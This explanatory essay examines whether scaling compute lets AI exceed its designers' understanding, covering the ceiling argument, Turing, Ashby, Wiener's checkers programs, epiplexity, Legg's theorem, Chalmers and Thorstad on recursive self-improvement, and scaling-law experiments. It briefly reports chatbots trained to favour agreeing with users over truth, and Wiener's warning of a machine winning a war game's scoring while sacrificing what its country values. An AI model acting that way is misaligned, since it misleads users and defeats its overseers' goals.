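# Capability gains from scaling compute without designer insight into intelligence

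## The argument that designers cannot build a mind beyond their understanding

According to the ceiling argument, designers cannot build a mind whose workings exceed what they can understand. If this is true, human understanding limits machine intelligence, however much money and hardware people invest. Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, is the main reason to doubt the argument. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling, which means increasing model size, training data or computation while keeping the design mostly the same, and they know little about how the finished systems produce their abilities. Scaling may avoid the limit or only reach it later.

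In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To build a system with some ability, designers must know how that ability works.
2. People cannot know how abilities far above their own work.
3. Therefore people cannot build a system whose abilities lie far above their own.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Published defences tend to support only one.

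### Defenders and critics of the premises

The physicist David Deutsch stated the premise about building in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that nobody could program an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, without first working out what functionality it must have. He thought this required a philosophical account of how people create new explanations. In the longer original, he compared trying to build an AGI without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if people build them tall enough. Deutsch still thought AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain, and he thought it plausible that only a single idea was missing.

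Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar argument in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought the necessary software could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. He expected a "complexity brake" to slow the work, because each advance in understanding reveals a more complicated level beneath. Allen concluded only that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, and AI Impacts found his evidence too qualitative to support even that claim.

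The classic source for the premise about knowing is *The Sensory Order* (1952), by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek treated explanation as a form of classification, in which a brain builds a model of a thing by sorting its parts under many headings at once. Suppose that every object either belongs or does not belong to each of ten classes. Ten labels describe any single object completely, but an apparatus that responds differently to every possible combination needs 1,024 responses. Hayek inferred that an explaining agent must be more complex than what it explains, and that the human brain can therefore never fully explain its own operations. By the same reasoning, it would be even less able to explain a mind more complex than itself.

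Hayek's position is weaker support for a ceiling on machines than it may seem, for two reasons. First, he distinguished explaining the principle, which covers what all phenomena of a kind have in common, from explaining the detail, which would let someone predict a particular case. A physicist may know exactly how waves form on water but be unable to predict the shape of one wave at one spot in the ocean. Hayek's absolute limit applies to explaining the full detail, so people could still explain the principle. Second, his proof is about explaining, so it limits building only if builders must be able to explain what they build.

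The published work closest to the whole argument is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), by Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They claim that the only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They argue that mathematicians cannot construct such models for complex systems such as the brain, so AGI is impossible in roughly the way that a perpetual motion machine is. They extend this verdict to deep neural networks and any future AI software, and they deny that engineers will ever match even the general cognitive performance of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument.

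The computer scientist William Rapaport objected to the book's mathematical argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), replying that it shows artificial general intelligence to be impossible in practice with current techniques, but not logically impossible. This leaves the practical obstacle in place. Deep learning challenges a different step, the claim that emulating the brain is the only route to such intelligence, because the developers of language models never wrote down a predictive model of a brain.

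Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute both premises in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, they say it is more arrogant than humble to predict that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people did in 2025. They grant that AI today resembles alchemy more than chemistry. Against the premise about building, they argue in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* that developers have come this far with gradient descent, which requires no understanding of intelligence, and that natural selection had no such understanding either. The strength of this argument depends on what gradient descent does.

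### How a neural network acquires its abilities

A neural network consists of a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed recipe of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. In *A Full Description of an LLM*, Yudkowsky and Soares work through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose 405 billion parameters Meta released to the public. It is older and simpler than the current leading systems but shows the general pattern. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of 16,384 numbers for each one. These lists then pass through 126 layers of arithmetic. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes into each token's list some information from the tokens before it, so the list for "right" can differ depending on whether the earlier text mentioned hands or answers. Another operation transforms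 each list separately. At the end, the model assigns each of 128,256 tokens a probability of coming next.

Meta's engineers wrote the recipe but did not choose the model's 405 billion parameters, which started out random. Training adjusts them by comparing the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next in the text. This comparison produces the loss, a measure of average error, which developers commonly calculate as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits, so a lower loss means better predictions.

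Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each parameter *w*, calculus gives the slope of the loss *L*: how fast *L* would change if *w* rose very slightly while everything else stayed the same. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this on many batches of text. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 38 septillion arithmetic operations (38 followed by 24 zeros). No one entered the meaning of "right" at any point, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that nobody knows what the 16,384 numbers for that word mean.

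In this first stage, which developers call pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large collection of text or code. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen offered an explanation of why prediction might produce more than fluent imitation, tracing how the loss per character falls during training. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. Further gains are small and harder to achieve. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen's thesis is that the remaining gap contains everything that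 takes reasoning, such as knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character in a story is still alive. The figures are approximate, and Branwen admitted that the thesis had long felt "too much like a magic trick".

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and needs no text to copy. The system makes attempts, a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person or a verifier, which is an automatic procedure such as a proof checker, a software test suite or the rules of a game. This matters for the ceiling argument because pretraining takes its target from existing text, most of it written by humans, while a verifier can reward an attempt that no person has ever made.

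### Three senses of understanding

Whether Meta's engineers understood what they built depends on what "understood" means, and the ceiling argument is persuasive in large part because it treats three senses of the word as one.

Developers largely lack knowledge of the mechanism, meaning knowledge of how a finished system produces its abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why those operations lead to the behaviour they observed. In the philosophy of science, *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes the same distinction. Building on Paul Humphreys's work on opacity, it notes that scientists know the general forms a network's architecture can take but do not understand how the trained network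 represents its subject.

Knowledge of the method means knowing which training procedure produces a capable system, without knowing how that system works. Developers have a good deal of this knowledge, much of it gained by trial and error. For example, Llama uses a formula called SwiGLU, which researchers found by testing many variants and keeping the ones that performed well. Their paper offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". This knowledge requires even less understanding than Hayek's explanation of the principle, since an engineer can use the formula without knowing why it helps.

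The remaining sense is the ability to distinguish better outputs from worse ones, either directly or by building a test. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this ability a central place in the history of the field. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the discipline of testing in AI "substitutes for" prior understanding rather than deriving from it. Standard tests turn performance into an explicit target, and developers then refine whatever raises the score and discard the rest. He adds that the success of scaling has reduced the need for explanations, because more data and computation often bring improvement without them. However, a good score does not guarantee the ability that the developers wanted. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily against grass than on a beach, and chatbots that put agreeing with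 their users ahead of the truth because training rewarded agreement.

Scaling removes the need to understand the mechanism, but designers still need a training procedure that works and a standard of better and worse, such as the next token in a text or the verdict of a proof checker. The premise about building therefore weakens to the claim that designers need a method that produces an ability and a way to detect it. Even combined with the premise about knowing, this claim does not imply a general ceiling, because people can often recognise achievements they could not have produced. For example, a mathematician may be able to check a proof line by line without being able to find it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) cites an eighty-year-old conjecture overturned by a system trained to continue text, although the creators of such systems do not fully understand how the systems solve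 problems. This is one result in a field where checking is unusually reliable, and a ceiling could still appear where the method stops working or the checking fails.

### The scaling claim

The claim that computation can stand in for insight predates current language models. Its best-known short statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own knowledge of the subject, which helped at first but later held progress back, and general methods that used more computation overtook their systems. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

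Sutton's argument still requires some insight from designers, because somebody has to invent the "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, by which a system can discover things for itself. He wanted designers to build in only these methods and leave out people's theories about the contents of minds. He also said the lesson depends on the cost of computation continuing to fall exponentially.

Branwen went further, in response to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once developers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. This implies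 that developers may already have a general method that is good enough, whereas Sutton's lesson leaves room for a long search for better ones.

Neither essay amounts to a test. Sutton chose four fields that fit his account and did not count exceptions, while Branwen extended trends from a run of recent successes. Branwen wrote "I don't know" about which abilities a further drop in loss would bring. The essay also lists reasons for doubt, including that the method might need more text than exists, impossibly large networks, or a different design.

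### Four conditions that could bring the ceiling back

Once the ceiling argument no longer rests on knowledge of the mechanism, it survives as a set of more specific worries. Scaling could stop short under any of four conditions:

1. Exhausted data: developers run out of material from which a larger network could learn anything new.
2. A target capped at human level: training rewards a system for matching people and gives it nothing for surpassing them.
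3. No way to judge results: neither people nor any test they can build distinguishes a better output from a worse one.
4. No more computation: the cost or supply of chips and electricity prevents developers from enlarging their training runs.

Theoretical work from Alan Turing and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby onwards can show whether a maker's limits must carry over to the thing made. That bears on the questions of the capped target and of judging results, but theory cannot show when data or chips will run short. The most direct evidence about running out of data comes from experiments that increase computation while holding the amount of text fixed, though their results hold only for the range of model sizes already trained.

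Researchers can test whether imitation limits a system to the level of the people it imitates by studying learners trained on human examples. They can also train a system on its own attempts and see how far it gets without a human example to match. Most such experiments use games, mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, so they are weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

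Historical studies measure algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach the same performance as training methods improve. They can indicate how much progress would continue if computation stopped growing, and how much of it came from people's ideas. Laboratory records show whether gains persist in the largest training runs, but companies decide what to publish. Inspecting trained models tests the premise about building most directly, by measuring how much of the mechanism developers know while abilities rise. It may also offer another way to judge a system whose outputs nobody can check. Forecasts can cover all four conditions at once, but they record the expectations of informed people who rely on the same incomplete evidence.

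## Theoretical arguments for and against the limit

Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and estimated how long people would need to program a winning machine by hand. He guessed that the program would take up about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years, if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method, and proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. His account of how this would work is an early argument against the premise about building.

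### Learning from a teacher or from a test

Turing expected experimenters to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it. The experimenter therefore needs some knowledge of the method but little knowledge of the machine's internal workings. Turing wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may still predict some of the machine's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

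Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and his own experiments had taught one child machine only a few things. A teacher's ignorance also does not imply that the pupil can overtake the teacher. Turing pointed out that if the teacher communicates only by reward and punishment, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. More important for the ceiling argument, he described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". If the machine has to satisfy its teacher, it can improve only as far as the teacher can tell good work from better. This limit does not apply to a criterion such as winning at chess, which does not require a teacher who could win.

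In his 1952 article *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby answered that it can, through variation and selection. A random source proposes ways of playing, including some the designer would never have considered, and a test of success keeps the better ones. The designer has to supply the source and the test but not the strategy. Ashby (1956) developed the idea into a plan for amplifying intelligence. The editor's note to a reprint of the 1956 article explains that generating possible moves or answers is easy and selecting the right ones is hard, so a program that does the selecting amplifies its author's power to select. The editor concludes that, to the extent that intelligence consists of selection, people can build a machine more intelligent than its designer.

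How much a machine gains from more compute without designer insight depends on how it searches. Suppose a strategy consists of 40 yes-or-no choices and only one combination wins. A blind search may have to try all 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A machine that can test each choice separately needs at most 80 trials. Gradient descent has an advantage of this kind because it calculates a direction of improvement for every parameter. When only complete success counts and chance almost never produces it, selection usually has no better candidate to keep.

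By the end of the 1950s, programs had done in checkers what Ashby described for chess. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The programs he described score each possible move by weighting factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. A learning program stops playing from time to time, goes over past games, and looks for the weights that fit best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers. The designers still chose the list of factors and the general form of the strategy. As a result, the programs were clumsy in the endgame, which they played by the same strategy as the rest of the game.

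Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that the understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task. He also warned that if a war game's rules for victory differ from what a country wants, a machine trained on that game may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

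Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.

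Samuel and Wiener disagreed more about where the machine's play comes from than about how good it can be. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he later commented on Wiener's work, Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought of as their own. He had put into his program a procedure for adjusting weights without knowing in advance which weights were best, so his reply to Wiener is compatible with a machine that exceeds its programmer. The reply would support a ceiling only if "put in" meant something stronger, that the programmer had already supplied all the information in the machine's skill.

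### Whether computation can create information

Classical information theory seems to support this stronger reading. Suppose that some data *X* carry information about a source *W*, and a program computes *Y* from *X*. According to the data processing inequality, *Y* cannot carry more information about *W* than *X* did:

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

A similar result holds for Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then *K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*, where *c* is a constant. These results seem hard to reconcile with self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself. AlphaZero, the successor to the self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero, starts with the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, both short to describe, and ends with superhuman play and megabytes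 of learned parameters. Yet by either measure, it has learned almost nothing that was not in the short description.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion, because both measures assume an observer with unlimited computation. For such an observer, knowing the rules of chess is enough to know the best move in every position. Turing had described the same mistake, writing that people assume a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and then see no value in working them out.

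Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with a time limit *T*. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within that limit, and choose the program *P*\* that makes this sum as small as possible:

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can extract from them. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer. A long series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a sequence of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either.

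Computation can create information for an observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a string of *n* bits that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. The string contains only *k* bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, but Finzi and colleagues prove that it contains nearly *n* bits for one with limited time, if such generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture. The classical results therefore fail for such observers, but the added bits are noise rather than the structure a learner needs.

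To look for structure, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces repetitive patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, which produces rows the models could not distinguish from random ones. On rule 54, the loss kept falling during training, and the models learned a large amount of structure. All three rules are equally simple, and generating each dataset took the same amount of computation, so computation creates something to learn only when the process is suitable.

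Another of their experiments addresses the worry that the training target is capped at human level. A simple program generated sequences of eight symbols, using fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which. The researchers showed the model some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The model learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, which the generating program never did. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the case. A model that predicts human text may similarly need abilities that the writers did not use to write it.

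This answer does more to rebut the claim that progress is impossible than to show that progress will happen. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues have proved only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. They think there is probably no general limit on how much longer a learned program can be than the program that generated its data, but they have not proved this.

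### Predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Even a learner with unlimited time and data faces a different limit. Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* covers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg examined how complex a predictor must be to learn every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most *n* bits.

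The proof starts with any predictor *p* and builds a sequence to defeat it. A second program runs *p*, sees which digit it predicts, and outputs the other one, so *p* is wrong every time. This second program is only slightly longer than *p*, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* or more:

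*K*(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*

Legg then proved that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful of these predictors by proof. Suppose they could prove, for some very large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first such proof, and print the predictor. That program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to state *n*, so the predictor it prints would be simple. But a predictor this powerful has to be complex, so no such proof can exist once *n* passes some threshold. The threshold depends on the formal system, and Legg put it at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. Powerful predictors do exist above the threshold, with a complexity only slightly greater than *n*. He concluded that researchers who want very general predictors will eventually have to rely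 mainly on experiment.

This result gives limited support to the premise about knowing, because it identifies something about powerful predictors that nobody can prove. It does not support the premise about building, because a trained system can take complexity from its data and become far more complex than anything its designers wrote. Developers can also test a system without a proof, but only on the cases they try.

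Legg's standard is also far higher than a useful machine has to meet. The sequences that make it hard to meet are practically impossible to compute. He showed that a single simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, beyond an early stretch, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th digit. The predictor runs all short programs and predicts with one that has matched the sequence so far. Computation does replace insight in this idealised setting, though no real computer could run this predictor on more than tiny cases.

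### Natural selection as a precedent

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution against the premise that building intelligence requires understanding it, because evolution is a blind search that did produce intelligence. They add that selection did not have to find every human ability separately, since more or less the same genes that gave people the brains to chip handaxes also gave them the brains to build nuclear reactors. This makes it less likely that human abilities came from a long series of unrelated lucky finds, although the general ability could itself have been luck.

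Even if developers don't need to understand intelligence to create it, searching for it may take more computation than they can obtain. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Natural selection acted on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and simulating all their nervous systems would take far more computation than any supercomputer in 2012 could supply. A deliberate search could take much less. Natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, producing intelligence only as a by-product, and mutations occur without regard to whether they help. Developers can select for intelligence directly and use gradient descent to find improvements, though nobody knows how much computation these advantages save.

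Shulman and Bostrom also discuss an observer-selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers have anyone to collect evidence. Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, a large enough universe will have some planets that produce it. Everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on one of those planets. Evolution's success on Earth therefore may not show that it was easy, and a rerun of the same process might almost always fail.

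The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, they should give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Some evidence is also less affected by the bias. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable problem-solving abilities separately from the human line, and people would exist whether or not they had. These cases suggest that some steps towards intelligence evolve fairly easily, but they provide little evidence about the last steps to human intelligence.

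The selection effect weakens forecasts more than it weakens the case against the premise that building intelligence requires understanding it. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet among billions, that would still show it can arise without anyone understanding it. But if it arose by luck, developers would have less reason to expect that they can repeat the result at a cost they can bear. Training experiments can give better evidence on whether they can, as long as researchers report failed runs as well as successful ones.

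### Methods that extend beyond the human level

A method that reaches human-level intelligence might be unable to go beyond it. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed this possibility in 2010 with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If the first human-level AI comes from such a method, a system above human level should follow soon. This is close to true by definition, so the dispute is about whether human-level AI will come from an extendible method.

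Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at it. Chalmers saw the same problem in brain emulation, copying a brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Beyond a certain point, greater accuracy would make the copy more like the original but not more intelligent, although an emulated brain could run faster and people might find ways to modify it. Hand-written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people can improve the program, the learning algorithm or the selection procedure and try again. Chalmers doubted that hand-written programs would succeed. He also thought that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware, since nobody had yet come close to finding the right algorithms.

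Deep learning has features of both sides of this division. Developers can extend it with more computation and better training methods. However, a system that learns only to reproduce human work partly resembles an emulation, because perfect success would make it a perfect copy of what people produce. The experiment with hidden probabilities by Finzi and colleagues suggests that this comparison is too pessimistic, since good prediction can require more than producing the original did. The comparison does not apply to reinforcement learning with a verifier, which does not train the system to reproduce human work.

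Chalmers also considered another form of the ceiling argument, in which people's capacity to create intelligence stops exactly at the human level. He thought this was not very plausible on its face but did not rule it out.

Even an extendible method may reach a limit. Chalmers's argument for machines far more intelligent than people assumes that each system is better at designing its successor in proportion to its own gain in intelligence. He recognised that this assumption could fail. A 10% improvement might allow only a 5% improvement in the next system, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would compound to about 21% in total, after which progress would effectively stop.

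Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not justified the growth it needs. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives several of his reasons. Spending on drug and agricultural research shows that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. Progress may also run into bottlenecks, because a process cannot run faster than its slowest part. For example, if a tenth of a research project's time goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the project only tenfold.

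These are good reasons to demand evidence for very rapid growth, but diminishing returns do not rule it out. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also lets AI systems do twice as much research per year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, so progress slows. Predicting which will happen requires measuring the returns to research, because ideas get harder to find in both cases. Even in the first case, bottlenecks could still stop the acceleration.

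Chalmers also replied that a limited gain in intelligence could still have large effects if it came with a large gain in speed. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a version of the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics. This version requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. It is easier to defend than the claim Thorstad attacks, so Thorstad and the paper could both be right. Thorstad's objections also do not imply a limit at the human level. A research process with steeply diminishing returns could still produce machines much more intelligent than their designers, but more slowly or at greater cost.

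### Which premise each argument defeats

Turing, Ashby and Wiener together refute the premise that designers must understand a capability to build it, in cases where they have a workable learning procedure and a reliable test of success. Turing explains how a teacher can be ignorant of the mechanism, Ashby explains how a machine can find what its designer did not know, and Wiener's checkers programs are an actual example. Evolution produced general intelligence without a designer's understanding, but this doesn't show that people have the resources to copy the process. Finzi and colleagues answer the objection that a system can't gain anything from its own computation, which would have restored the premise.

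A counterexample to the premise about knowing must be a system that exceeds people but that people still understand. Yudkowsky and Soares give one in If Anyone Builds It. The engineers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, wrote its code by hand and knew all the principles by which it worked. This refutes the premise for one narrow ability. Legg's theorem supports the premise for very general predictors, but it rules out only a proof of their full power, not an explanation of how they work.

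Chalmers gives a reason to expect that a successful method will pass the human level if people can extend it, while Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that it will quickly go far beyond that level. These arguments defeat neither premise.

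## Training experiments with more compute and with limited data

Researchers have trained hundreds of small and medium-sized language models to measure two things that theory does not determine: how much a system gains from each increase in computation, and what happens once the supply of text stops growing. They varied one factor at a time and recorded the pretraining loss.

### How loss falls as models grow

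In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Most of their models were transformers, the layered design with attention that Llama also uses. When neither text nor training time limited a model, each doubling of its size lowered the loss by about 5%. Doubling the total computation lowered it by only about 3.4%, even with the best split between model size and training length. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

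Design details mattered much less than size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports the scaling claim within one family of designs, but it doesn't show how much insight people needed to find that family.

Model size and training data had to grow together, because increasing only one brought diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional computation to enlarge the model. Given ten times the computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had 280 billion parameters, far more than GPT-3, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

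The recommendation turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used as much computation as Gopher but had fewer parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

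Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent, which developers usually lower on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, but models do best when the schedule matches the length of the run. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. The correction came from more experiments, which improved researchers' knowledge of how to train models without explaining how the models work.

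### What running out of data means in numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters that has trained on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*E* is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from the model's limited size. *A* sets the scale of this loss, and *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as *N* grows. *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from limited training data, and *B* and *β* play the same roles there. Researchers fit all five constants to the results of training runs.

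The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published fit their own results badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered this by reconstructing 240 of the results from the colours of points in a published chart. One cause was rounding, and another was a fitting program that had stopped too early, as the Hoffmann team confirmed. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20:

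*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. If developers kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens but made the model larger without limit, the size term (0.0815) would shrink toward zero and the loss would level off at about 1.892. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, a loss of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−*L*) for the correct token.

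| Model size | Training data | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.892 | 15.1% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 16.2% |

On this fit, if training data ran out at Chinchilla's scale, the loss could not fall by the last 0.075, which is nearly half of the improvement still possible. These figures are approximate, because the standard error of *E* alone is 0.03 and the limits extrapolate far beyond any model in the experiments. With Hoffmann's published constants, the part due to limited data would be about 0.163, more than twice as large.

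Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's versions. On one large set of training runs, it roughly halved the prediction error within the measured range but barely reduced it for the most distant extrapolations. A bigger limitation is that Hoffmann's formula describes a single model trained on each piece of text about once. The floor of 1.892 therefore applies to that way of training, and a better method might get below it with the same text.

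### What scaling laws leave unexplained

Scaling laws describe how much the loss falls but not why. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation by studying how models learn during training, mostly using models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. The loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after several thousand steps. Larger models generally reached a lower loss before this slowdown and improved faster after it.

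Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to conflict between examples, where a parameter change that improves predictions of some tokens worsens predictions of others. During the slowdown, the share of these gains and losses that cancelled out rose from about 50% to 95%, which by itself cut net progress tenfold. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't establish why larger networks suffer less from the conflict. But a training method that reduced the conflict directly could give a small model some of the advantages of a large one, so insight might replace some scaling. The researchers propose such a method as future work.

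Scaling laws do not show which abilities appear at which loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power law of computation. Experiments could refute it, for example by showing that loss had stopped falling. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment can refute it, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

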